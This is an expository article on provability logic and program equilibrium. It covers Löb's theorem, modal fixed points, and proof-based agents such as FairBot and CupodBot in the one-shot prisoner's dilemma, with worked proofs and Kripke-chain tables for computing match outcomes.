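The second axiom and the second rule are two of the derivability conditions from arithmetic, and the remaining condition, □A → □□A, is a theorem of GL. The last axiom expresses Löb's theorem, which states that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Similarly, if GL proves □A → A, then it proves A, because the second rule gives □(□A → A), the last axiom then gives □A, and □A together with □A → A gives A.

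GL does not prove □A → A for every A, although every instance is true when □ means provability in PA. If it did, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, the formula expressing PA's consistency, and the argument just given would then derive ⊥.

Two theorems, one for each direction, establish that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its variables with arithmetical sentences. One can therefore solve an agent's equation in GL and apply the answer to the agent. *A primer on provability logic* recommends relying on these theorems instead of memorising the axioms.

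### Existence and uniqueness of modal fixed points

A formula A(p) is *modalized* in p if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. For example, ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not, because its first p is outside the box.

The modal fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, states that if A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula B such that

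GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B),

where B does not contain p and has no variables that A(p) lacks. The diagonal lemma already supplied a sentence equivalent to a condition on itself. The modal theorem goes further, because B is an explicit formula in which the self-reference has disappeared. Most proofs of the theorem include a procedure for calculating B.

By the uniqueness theorem, any two solutions are provably equivalent. If GL also proves C ↔ A(C), then GL proves B ↔ C. Barasz and colleagues extend this to sentences of arithmetic. If PA proves φ ↔ A(φ) and ψ ↔ A(ψ), then PA proves φ ↔ ψ, even if neither φ nor ψ can be written in the language of GL. This extension covers FairBot's own formula and any other formula that satisfies FairBot's equation.

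The proof of uniqueness is short given Löb's theorem. Let φ and ψ be two solutions, and let E be the sentence φ ↔ ψ.

1. Reason inside PA and assume □E, that φ and ψ are provably equivalent. Then a proof of any statement about φ yields a proof of the same statement about ψ, and vice versa. Replacing φ by ψ inside a box therefore does not change whether the boxed formula is provable.
2. In A(φ), every φ is inside a box. So A(φ) and A(ψ) are equivalent.
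3. Since φ is equivalent to A(φ) and ψ to A(ψ), φ and ψ are equivalent. PA has now proved □E → E.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

Step 2 uses the requirement that A be modalized. The equation p ↔ p, where A(p) is simply p, does not meet this requirement, and every sentence solves it. The assumption □E does not allow one to replace φ by ψ in this case, because φ is not inside a box.

### Four equations

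When A(p) is a boxed formula □C(p), replacing p with ⊤ gives the fixed point □C(⊤). When A(p) is a negated box ¬□C(p), replacing p with ⊥ gives the fixed point ¬□C(⊥). For example, the solution of p ↔ □(p → q) is □(⊤ → q), which simplifies to □q.

The four simplest equations describe agents that play against themselves. Let p mean that the agent cooperates with itself.

| Equation | The agent cooperates exactly when | Solution | Move against itself |
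|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | PA proves that the opponent cooperates | ⊤ | C |
| p ↔ ¬□p | PA does not prove that the opponent cooperates | ¬□⊥ | C |
| p ↔ □¬p | PA proves that the opponent defects | □⊥ | D |
| p ↔ ¬□¬p | PA does not prove that the opponent defects | ⊥ | D |

Putting each solution back into its equation confirms it.

FairBot's equation when it plays itself is p ↔ □p. If p = ⊤, the right side is □⊤. GL proves ⊤ and therefore □⊤, so both sides are true and FairBot cooperates with itself. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, and Löb answered that PA proves every such sentence.

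The equation p ↔ ¬□p has the solution p = ¬□⊥. Substituting it gives ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because a proof of a contradiction yields a proof of anything. For the right-to-left direction, ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, so Löb's axiom, □(□A → A) → □A, with ⊥ for A, gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥.

**p ↔ □¬p.** With p = □⊥ the equation is again □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥.

Setting p = ⊥ satisfies p ↔ ¬□¬p. The right side becomes ¬□¬⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊤. Since □⊤ is a theorem, both sides are false.

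In the first and last cases, PA proves what the agent does. In the two middle cases, the move depends on whether PA is consistent. Since PA is consistent, the agent with solution ¬□⊥ cooperates and the agent with solution □⊥ defects, but proving either fact requires PA+1.

The first and last agents both try to match their opponent, yet one cooperates with itself and the other defects. This is because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate, while the agent in the last row needs one to defect, and each finds its proof in self-play. Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem philosophically consistent for two FairBots, and that requiring a proof for cooperation breaks the symmetry.

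When two different agents meet, there are two unknowns. For two separately written FairBots, let p mean that the first cooperates with the second, and q that the second cooperates with the first, so that p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. Substituting the second equation into the first gives p ↔ □□p, whose solution is □□⊤, which is equivalent to ⊤. Solving one equation and substituting the result into the others works for any number of equations, as *A primer on provability logic* explains, and the solutions are again unique up to provable equivalence.

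### Modal agents

Barasz and colleagues define a class of agents to which these theorems always apply. An agent X is a *modal agent* if a formula φ, in which every variable lies inside a box, gives its move against every opponent Z:

PA ⊢ [X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], ..., [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

Here Y₁, ..., Yₙ is a fixed list of simpler modal agents. X's move may depend on what PA can prove about how Z acts against X and against the agents on the list.

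An agent's *rank* makes "simpler" precise. A modal agent has rank 0 if it needs no list, and rank k if all the agents on its list have ranks below k. CooperateBot (φ = ⊤), DefectBot (φ = ⊥) and FairBot (φ = □p) have rank 0. JustBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot is on its list and its definition gives it rank 1. An agent may not appear on its own list, directly or through other agents. Letting φ also mention X's own move would not enlarge the class, because the fixed-point theorem can remove that reference.

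When two modal agents X and Y meet, their formulas alone determine what they do. X's formula expresses X's move in terms of Y's moves against X and against the agents on X's list. Y's formula expresses Y's move against X in terms of X's moves against Y and against the agents on Y's list. Substituting one into the other gives a single equation for X's move against Y. The other terms in this equation come from matches in which an agent of lower rank has replaced X or Y. We can solve those matches first in the same way, and the process ends because ranks cannot fall below 0. The remaining equation is modalized, so it has exactly one solution.

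The match between JustBot and FairBot depends on the match between two FairBots, which gives ⊤. JustBot's move is then □⊤, so it cooperates. FairBot's move is □[JB(FB) = C], where JB is JustBot and FB is FairBot. Since PA proves that JustBot cooperates, this is also equivalent to □⊤. Two players can therefore write such agents independently, with different variable names, comments or Gödel numberings, without changing the outcome.

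Barasz and colleagues call two agents Y and Y′ *behaviourally equivalent* if, for every opponent Z, PA proves that both make the same move against Z. A modal agent X also makes the same move against both, even if their source code differs, because X's formula refers only to its opponent's moves against certain agents. PA proves that Y and Y′ make the same moves against those agents, and replacing sentences in a modal formula with provably equivalent ones does not change the formula's value.

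CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, because it cooperates with itself but defects against a rewritten copy that PA proves equivalent to it. The agent that cooperated with FairBot and exploited JustBot is not a modal agent either, because FairBot and JustBot are behaviourally equivalent.

Behavioural equivalence requires a *proof* that two agents act alike, not just that they do. For example, DefectBot always defects, and so does an agent with the formula □⊥, which cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. Let X be the modal agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against it. X cooperates with DefectBot, because PA proves that DefectBot defects. X defects against the other agent, because PA does not prove ¬□⊥. X therefore distinguishes two opponents that always make the same move.

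### When the order of proofs matters

The box states only that a proof exists. Suppose an agent instead searches PA's proofs in numerical order and acts on the first one that settles its opponent's move. It cooperates if that proof shows that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects if the proof shows that the opponent defects or if no such proof exists. Whether this agent cooperates depends on which of two proofs comes first, and no formula of GL can express that.

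J. Barkley Rosser used this kind of comparison in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Here □ᴿφ means "some number encodes a PA proof of φ, and no smaller number encodes a PA proof of ¬φ". Since PA is consistent, □ᴿφ is true exactly when □φ is. But PA does not prove its own consistency, and the two predicates satisfy different laws inside PA.

In self-play, the agent's equation is p ↔ □ᴿp. Both a true and a false sentence solve it.

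- Take 0 = 0 for p. Some number n encodes a proof of it. PA can check n and each of the finitely many smaller numbers, and none of those encodes a proof of 0 ≠ 0. So PA proves □ᴿ(0 = 0), and both sides of the equation are true.
- Take 0 = 1 for p. Some number m encodes a proof of 0 ≠ 1. PA can check that no number up to m encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would have to come later, after a proof of its negation. So PA proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1), and both sides are false.

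The equation is therefore compatible with either cooperation or defection, and which move the agent makes depends on its particular formula and the order of PA's proofs. The uniqueness argument fails at step 1 because, although a proof that φ and ψ are equivalent converts a proof of φ into a proof of ψ, the new proof may come after a proof of ¬ψ in that order.

By contrast, the solutions of p ↔ ¬□ᴿp need not be provably equivalent. These solutions, called Rosser sentences, are equivalent to "if I have a proof, my negation has an earlier one". They are all true, but PA proves none of them. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay showed in 1979 that whether PA proves them all equivalent to each other depends on the proof predicate, the formula that expresses "y encodes a proof of x". PA does so for some standard predicates but not for others.

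Blanck's *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates* (2006) explains the result by rearranging proofs. The construction starts from an ordinary proof predicate and keeps a list of its Rosser sentences. If a proof or refutation of a listed sentence ever appeared, the new predicate would start placing the proofs of listed sentences and their negations in a chosen order. Using the same order for every listed sentence makes all Rosser sentences equivalent, while putting the proof first for one and the refutation first for another makes those two inequivalent. Because PA is consistent, no such proof or refutation ever appears, and the proofs are never rearranged. But PA cannot prove that none will appear, so the planned order affects which equivalences PA can prove.

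These predicates were designed for the purpose, and the result does not show what happens with an ordinary predicate. Solovay (2003) wrote in *Rosser sentences* that he did not know whether all Rosser sentences are equivalent under the definitions of proof and Gödel numbering in Kleene's textbook, or under those in Shoenfield's, or even whether the two books give the same answer.

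## Proving that two agents cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although a natural first guess is that both defect. Levine describes the intuition behind this guess as a regress in which each program waits to prove something about the other, which is waiting in turn. Neither search seems to have anywhere to start, so it appears that both must fail and both programs reach the line `return D`.

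The guess is wrong, since ⊤ is the only solution to p ↔ □p. But that result relied on Löb's theorem without proving it, and the proof also shows what the two programs find when they search. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to apply the theorem to this game, in an unpublished draft, *Self-referential algorithms for cooperation in one-shot games*. Barasz and colleagues, who published the agent as FairBot, reproduced his proof with his permission.

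### Löb's theorem, line by line

Löb's theorem states that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. The proof starts by applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if sentence number x has a PA proof, then φ". This gives a sentence L such that

PA ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

The rest of the proof uses the three derivability conditions. Condition 1 lets us put a box in front of any theorem of PA, condition 2 distributes a box over an implication, and condition 3 is □φ → □□φ.

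| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | the equivalence for L, left to right |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | condition 1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | condition 2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | condition 2 again, applied to the right side of line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → φ | line 6 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 8 | L | line 7 and the equivalence for L, right to left |
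| 9 | □L | condition 1, from line 8 |
| 10 | φ | lines 7 and 9 |

The first six lines hold for any φ and show that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The argument first uses the assumption at line 7 and cannot continue without it. If it could, PA would prove every sentence. Curry's paradox in ordinary language needs no such assumption. It uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ" and appears to prove any φ.

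Löb's theorem assumes that PA proves □φ → φ, not merely that the implication is true. Because PA is sound, the implication is true for every φ, so if truth were enough, PA would prove 0 = 1. When φ is ⊥, the implication becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which states that PA is consistent. As Levine notes, Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it proves a contradiction.

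PA therefore proves □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. The theorem is still useful because the implication can be easy to prove even when there is no obvious direct proof of φ, as with FairBot.

### Two FairBots

Suppose first that the two programs are exact copies of FairBot, and let A be the sentence [FB(FB) = C]. FairBot's definition gives PA ⊢ A ↔ □A. The direction □A → A is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so PA ⊢ A. Both copies therefore find a proof of A and cooperate.

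Here are the ten lines in words, with A in place of φ. L is equivalent to "if L is provable, FairBot cooperates with its copy". Suppose L has a proof. Then PA proves that if L is provable, FairBot cooperates. By checking the proof of L, PA also proves that L is provable. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and FairBot, which searches for such a proof, cooperates. This argument shows that if L is provable, FairBot cooperates, which is L itself. So L is provable, and FairBot cooperates.

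Each program searches through proofs without running the other or needing its result, so neither has to wait for the other. A proof about the opponent only has to use the fact, evident from the opponent's code, that a successful search leads to cooperation. It does not have to retrace that search.

The case of exact copies hides part of the mechanism, because the two programs' moves are then one and the same sentence. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two separately written FairBots. Let A be [FB₁(FB₂) = C] and B be [FB₂(FB₁) = C]. The definitions give PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B. Löb's theorem does not apply to either of these, since it needs the same sentence on both sides of the arrow. The conjunction A ∧ B supplies one:

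1. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two definitions.
2. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each half. This uses conditions 1 and 2.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from steps 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised arguments of this kind in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Levine reports that their software also writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs automatically.

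Two FairBots form a program equilibrium. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can earn 3 against it, and the best remaining payoff is the 2 that another FairBot already earns. Two CliqueBots are also in equilibrium, but only if both players submit the same text. In a workshop version of the FairBot paper, LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) stress that their agents don't need this prior coordination.

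All this concerns searches with no limit on proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources.

### Why the FairBots do not defect

Mutual defection seems as self-consistent as mutual cooperation. If neither FairBot finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, both defect, so "the opponent cooperates" is false in each case. Because PA is sound, it cannot prove a false sentence, so neither FairBot finds a proof, as assumed.

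The four steps above show that PA proves A ∧ B. Whether a proof exists is a fact about PA, so it is a mistake to treat it as an assumption one can make either way, even if the story in which no proof exists is consistent.

FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The derivation of mutual cooperation uses only the "if" direction. The "only if" direction makes FairBot unexploitable.

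To derive mutual defection in the same way, PA would have to prove that FairBot defects whenever PA proves that its opponent defects. This is true of FairBot, but PA cannot prove it in the match between two FairBots. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. PA would therefore have to rule out proving both that the opponent defects and that it cooperates, which amounts to proving PA consistent.

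If a proof triggers defection instead, the outcome reverses too. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the agent behind the equation p ↔ ¬□¬p, whose solution is ⊥:

```
CupodBot(opponent):
    if PA proves [opponent(CupodBot) = D]: return D
    else: return C
```

Let N be the sentence "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". The first line of the code gives PA ⊢ □N → N, so by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ N. Both copies find the proof and defect. For two separately written CupodBots, the earlier conjunction argument works with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

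Testing the two agents only against CooperateBot and DefectBot would reveal no difference between them. The table lists each agent's move and whether PA is enough to prove it or PA+1 is needed.

| Opponent | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C (PA) | C (PA+1) |
| DefectBot | D (PA+1) | D (PA) |
| A copy of itself | C (PA) | D (PA) |

CupodBot cooperates by default and FairBot defects by default, but two CupodBots do worse against each other than two FairBots do. CupodBot is also exploitable. Let J be the agent with the formula □⊥, which cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. J defects, but PA does not prove this, so CupodBot cooperates with J and earns 0 while J earns 3. Two CupodBots earn 1 each, so either player would gain by submitting J instead, and the pair is not a program equilibrium.

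### Payor's lemma

Löb's proof introduces the sentence L, which has nothing to do with the game. James Payor found a lemma that avoids it, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) uses the lemma to prove that a group of agents cooperates. Payor's lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. The whole proof takes six lines:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
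| 1 | x → (□x → x) | a tautology |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | conditions 1 and 2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | condition 1, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so applying the theorem would prove x immediately. Payor's stronger assumption lets us finish the proof without the theorem, and so without a diagonal sentence or condition 3.

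In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, 2023), x stands for "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness: if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. The lemma's assumption becomes "if the group verifies that it is trustworthy, it cooperates", and its conclusion is that the group cooperates.

His theorem concerns three agents, each with its own proof system that extends PA. Let E be the sentence that all three cooperate, and let □ᴱφ mean that all three systems prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □ᴱE → E. Taken together, the three rules give

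PA ⊢ □ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E.

This is the lemma's assumption with E in place of x and □ᴱ in place of the box. The new box satisfies conditions 1 and 2, the only ones the lemma requires, because each system's own box does. Hence PA ⊢ E. Payor's proof is clearly shorter than one that first establishes Löb's theorem. Critch counts about six lines of logic against about eighteen, though the exact ratio depends on how finely one divides the steps.

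FairBot has to prove that its opponent cooperates, whereas Critch's agents have to prove that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. A reader of his post objected that this conditional also holds if no such proof exists, so an agent that proved there was none would cooperate for a bad reason. This cannot happen in PA, because proving that *any* sentence is unprovable would prove PA consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

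If all the agents use PA, the condition holds exactly when PA proves E. Line 2 of Payor's proof gives □E → □(□E → E), and the converse is the Löb axiom of GL. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) also observes that the inference can be reversed in both results. So each agent cooperates if PA proves that everyone does. To be unexploitable, the agents must also cooperate *only* in that case, but Critch's theorem does not need to assume this.

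With two players, the corresponding agent cooperates exactly when PA proves "if it is provable that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If A means that the agent cooperates and B that its opponent does, the rule is A ↔ □(□A → B). Comments under Critch's post show that this reduces to FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B:

- *From □B to A.* B implies □A → B, so a proof of B yields a proof of □A → B, and the agent cooperates.
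- *From A to □B.* A is equivalent to a boxed sentence, so by condition 3 it implies its own provability, □A, and then □□A. A also implies □(□A → B) by definition. Condition 2 combines □□A and □(□A → B) into □B.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented this rule in March 2026 as a second and more promising kind of FairBot. Its author corrected this in July in a post titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

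Payor had similar doubts about his own variants. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), he remarks that their central mechanism resembles Löb's theorem, then derives the theorem from a sentence X with X ↔ □(X → φ), which he calls a loop-cutter. The resemblance is exact because, if L is Löb's diagonal sentence, □L satisfies the equation for X, and modal fixed points are unique, so X and □L are provably equivalent. Payor's lemma therefore gives a shorter proof from fewer assumptions about the box, but in PA it does not lead to cooperation in any case where Löb's theorem would not.

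### Different languages, encodings and proof systems

The proof that two separately written FairBots cooperate used only □B → A and □A → B. PA can verify both implications regardless of which programming language or Gödel numbering each player chose.

The FairBots don't have to search the same theory. Suppose FB₁ looks for proofs in a theory T₁ and FB₂ in a theory T₂, where both theories contain PA and PA can verify that they do. Let □₁ and □₂ mean provability in T₁ and T₂, and let A and B still stand for the two programs' cooperation. The definitions are now A ↔ □₁B and B ↔ □₂A.

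1. Any PA proof is also a proof in T₁ and in T₂, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□₁B ∧ □₂A).
2. By the definitions, PA ⊢ (□₁B ∧ □₂A) → (A ∧ B).
3. Hence PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

This PA proof is also a proof in T₁ and T₂, so both searches succeed. The proof uses only the fact that each program cooperates when its own search succeeds. It does not assume that either theory is sound, or even consistent.

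In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" (PA+1), and the other uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". No consistent theory could contain both axioms, but the two programs still cooperate because the proof they find uses neither. More generally, two FairBots cooperate if their theories share a core for which Löb's theorem holds and which can verify that both theories extend it.

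Cooperation also survives a larger difference, between a program that searches for proofs and one that runs its opponent. Oesterheld's 2022 note pairs FairBot with the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent unless it cooperates outright. Call the second program G. The proof again leads to Löb's theorem:

1. If PA proves that G cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with G. This is FairBot's definition.
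2. If FairBot cooperates with G, then G cooperates with FairBot. G either cooperates outright or copies a move that is C.
3. Therefore, if PA proves that G cooperates, G cooperates.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that G cooperates. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so does G.

"G cooperates" has to mean that G cooperates whatever its random numbers are. Oesterheld represents the randomness as an infinite string of binary digits that G receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, G cooperates outright when the first three digits are all 0. PA can then prove step 2 without probability theory by considering separately the strings that begin with three zeros and those that do not.

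G simulates FairBot at most once, and FairBot searches for a proof instead of simulating G, so the simulations don't nest. FairBot's search must have a limit, or G's simulation would never finish when no proof exists. Oesterheld sets this detail aside because Critch had already shown how to limit the search.

The note extends the result to every pairing of these two programs with each other and with two more. One is CIMCIC, which cooperates if PA proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The other is a version of PrudentBot, which also requires evidence that the opponent usually defects against DefectBot. If ε is not too large and PrudentBot's standard of evidence is not too strict, every pair cooperates and is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the four.

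### Searching in an unsound theory

A false axiom can make FairBot exploitable, even though the FairBot that assumed PA to be inconsistent cooperated with the other FairBots. FairBot is unexploitable only if what it proves about its opponents is true.

Let T be PA with the extra axiom □⊥. T is consistent, but the axiom is false. Let FairBot-T be the agent that cooperates exactly when T proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and let it play J, the agent with the formula □⊥:

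1. The sentence "J cooperates with FairBot-T" is □⊥.
2. □⊥ is an axiom of T, so T proves that J cooperates, in one line.
3. FairBot-T finds the proof and cooperates.
4. PA is in fact consistent, so □⊥ is false and J defects.

| Match | First agent's move | J's move | Payoffs (first agent, J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot (PA) against J | D | D | 1, 1 |
| FairBot (PA+1) against J | D | D | 1, 1 |
| FairBot-T against J | C | D | 0, 3 |

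The problem extends beyond J, which looks contrived. T proves that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so T proves □φ for every φ. This means T proves that every search for a PA proof succeeds. FairBot-T therefore cooperates with any opponent that cooperates if it finds a PA proof of some particular statement, even if no such proof exists.

Barasz and colleagues describe one such opponent, TrollBot, which cooperates with an agent exactly when PA proves that the agent cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot-T defects against DefectBot, because T is consistent and PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates". So PA does not prove that FairBot-T cooperates with DefectBot, and TrollBot defects against FairBot-T. But T proves that such a PA proof exists, so FairBot-T cooperates with TrollBot and earns 0.

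FairBot-T makes the right move against DefectBot, CooperateBot and other FairBots, so playing it against them would not reveal the flaw. It fails only against opponents that defect even though PA does not prove that they defect.

Against programs that always halt, a consistent theory containing PA is enough to make FairBot unexploitable. If such a program returns D, its computation can be written out as a proof in PA that it returns D, so no consistent theory containing PA proves that it returns C. J, written as a program, would search forever for a contradiction in PA, so it would defect only if the rules count an endless run as defection.

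If FairBot searches for proofs in an inconsistent theory, it will cooperate with every opponent, including DefectBot. A programmer can introduce an inconsistency through what looks like a safety measure, such as adding axioms stating that whatever the enlarged theory proves is true. The theory then proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ" for every φ. Löb's theorem applies to it just as it does to PA, so the theory proves every φ, including "DefectBot cooperates". PA+1 avoids this because its extra axiom concerns the consistency of PA, not of PA+1 itself.

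## Computing the outcome of a match

Each proof that two agents cooperate has needed its own idea, such as combining the statements about both agents' moves into one sentence. Failing to find a proof doesn't settle the outcome, because a proof may exist but be hard to find. For modal agents, the outcome can always be computed by filling in a small table.

The procedure works even though no computer could run the agents. Critch points out that they can find proofs of any length, and *Modal combat*, an introduction to these matches, gives them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any program halts. The procedure needs no oracle because it uses only the laws of the box and doesn't search for proofs.

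### Values at numbered worlds

In Kripke semantics, the standard way to interpret modal logic, a formula has a truth value at each of several "worlds". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares a world to a row of a truth table. Here the worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and two rules give the values:

- Within a world, ⊤ is true, ⊥ is false, and "not", "and", "or" and "if" work as usual.
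- □φ is true at world n if φ is true at every world below n.

There are no worlds below 0, so every boxed formula is true at world 0, even □⊥. At world 1, □φ is true exactly when φ is true at world 0. At world 2, □φ is true exactly when φ is true at both worlds 0 and 1.

In a modal agent's formula every variable lies inside a box, so the agent's move at world n depends only on moves at lower worlds. We can therefore start at world 0, where all the boxes are true, work out both agents' moves, and continue upward one world at a time. Once every box has the same value as at the previous world, nothing changes at higher worlds, so the moves at that world are the outcome of the match.

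### Three matches

For two separately written FairBots, let p mean that the first cooperates and q mean that the second cooperates. The equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

| World | □q | □p | FairBot 1 | FairBot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | true | C | C |

Both agents cooperate at world 0 because both boxes are true there. At world 1 the boxes refer to those moves, so they are true again and both agents cooperate. The same happens at every later world, so the outcome is mutual cooperation, as Löb's theorem showed.

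The numbering of the worlds in the table takes the place of Löb's theorem. Suppose □φ → φ is true at every world. At world 0, □φ is true, so φ is true. That makes □φ true at world 1, so φ is true there too, and so on upward. Each FairBot seems to wait for the other, but this regress stops at world 0. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* works downward instead, assuming that FairBot defects and looking for a contradiction at lower and lower worlds. For this match, that method required going four worlds deep and adding Löb's auxiliary sentence.

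Against DefectBot, FairBot's equation is still p ↔ □q, but now q ↔ ⊥.

| World | □q | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | false | D | D |

At world 0 the box is vacuously true, so FairBot cooperates even though DefectBot defects. At every later world the box is true only if DefectBot cooperated at all earlier worlds. DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot defects from world 1 on, and the match ends with both agents defecting.

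CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. In its match with FairBot, let p mean that FairBot cooperates and q mean that CupodBot cooperates. The match is described by the equations p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p.

| World | □q | □¬p | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | C | D |
| 1 | false | false | D | C |
| 2 | false | false | D | C |

At world 0, □q and □¬p are both true, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At world 1, □q is false because CupodBot defected at world 0, and □¬p is false because FairBot cooperated there. Both moves therefore switch at world 1, and they stay the same at every later world. In the resulting match, FairBot defects and earns 3, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0.

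Both proof searches fail, so each agent plays its default move. PA cannot prove either of these moves, because it never proves that a search of its own proofs fails.

Every box is true at world 0, whatever it contains, so an agent's action there doesn't depend on its opponent. FairBot cooperates with everyone at world 0, and CupodBot defects against everyone. Reading the outcome of this match at world 0 would therefore give the reverse of the correct result, with FairBot exploited and CupodBot earning 3.

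### Why the values settle

A boxed formula can change truth value only once, from true to false. If □φ is false at world n, then φ is false at some lower world. That world is also below every world after n, so □φ is false at all of those worlds too.

If the boxes have the same values at two consecutive worlds, those values and both agents' moves stay the same at every later world. This is because the values of the boxes at a world determine both agents' moves there and the value of every formula inside a box. Together, the values of the boxes and the formulas inside them determine the boxes at the next world, since □φ is true at n + 1 exactly when both □φ and φ are true at n.

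These facts limit how many worlds must be computed. Let b be the number of distinct boxed formulas in the equations, counting boxes inside other boxes. All b are true at world 0, and each step before the values settle makes at least one of them false. None can change after b steps, so the values at world b are final. The match between FairBot and DefectBot has one boxed formula and settles at world 1. FairBot's match with CupodBot has two, so it must settle by world 2, though it actually settles at world 1.

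It is a mistake to stop because the two *moves* repeat. The moves can stay the same while a box changes, and that box may alter a move later. Barasz and colleagues define a family of agents, WaitFairBot, for which this happens. Its member with K = 1 has the formula

¬□□⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p),

where p means that the opponent cooperates with it. Against CooperateBot, p is true at every world, so the second box is always true and only the other two matter.

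| World | □⊥ | □□⊥ | WaitFairBot | CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | D | C |
| 1 | false | true | D | C |
| 2 | false | false | C | C |
| 3 | false | false | C | C |

The moves are the same at worlds 0 and 1, where WaitFairBot defects, but the outcome is not yet settled. □⊥ changes between those worlds, which makes □□⊥ false at world 2, and WaitFairBot then cooperates. For general K, WaitFairBot's formula has K + 1 boxes in front of the first ⊥ and K in front of the second. Against CooperateBot, WaitFairBot defects up to world K and cooperates from world K + 1 on. So no fixed number of worlds is enough for every match, although b always is.

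### From worlds to proofs

The table gives the agents' real moves because of a completeness theorem, by which GL proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula is true at every numbered world. Barasz and colleagues treat the correspondence between GL and such chains of worlds as a folk theorem, meaning a result that specialists know but that has no standard source. Formulas with variables can require branching arrangements of worlds, but a single chain is enough here because, by the modal fixed-point theorem, each agent's move is equivalent to a formula without variables. That formula satisfies the agent's equation at every world, and the equation allows only one value at each world, so the formula's values are the ones in the table.

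The table also gives the theory needed to prove each result. Write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front. As the last table shows, □⊥ is true only at world 0, and □□⊥ only at worlds 0 and 1. In general, □ⁿ⊥ is true at the worlds below n and false from world n on. The strongest of the axioms that PA+n adds to PA is ¬□ⁿ⊥, which implies the others. Now suppose φ is true from world n on:

1. The formula ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ is true at every world. Below n its first half is false, and from n on its second half is true.
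2. By completeness, GL proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ.
3. PA therefore proves the corresponding sentence of arithmetic.
4. PA+n has ¬□ⁿ⊥ as an axiom, so PA+n proves φ.

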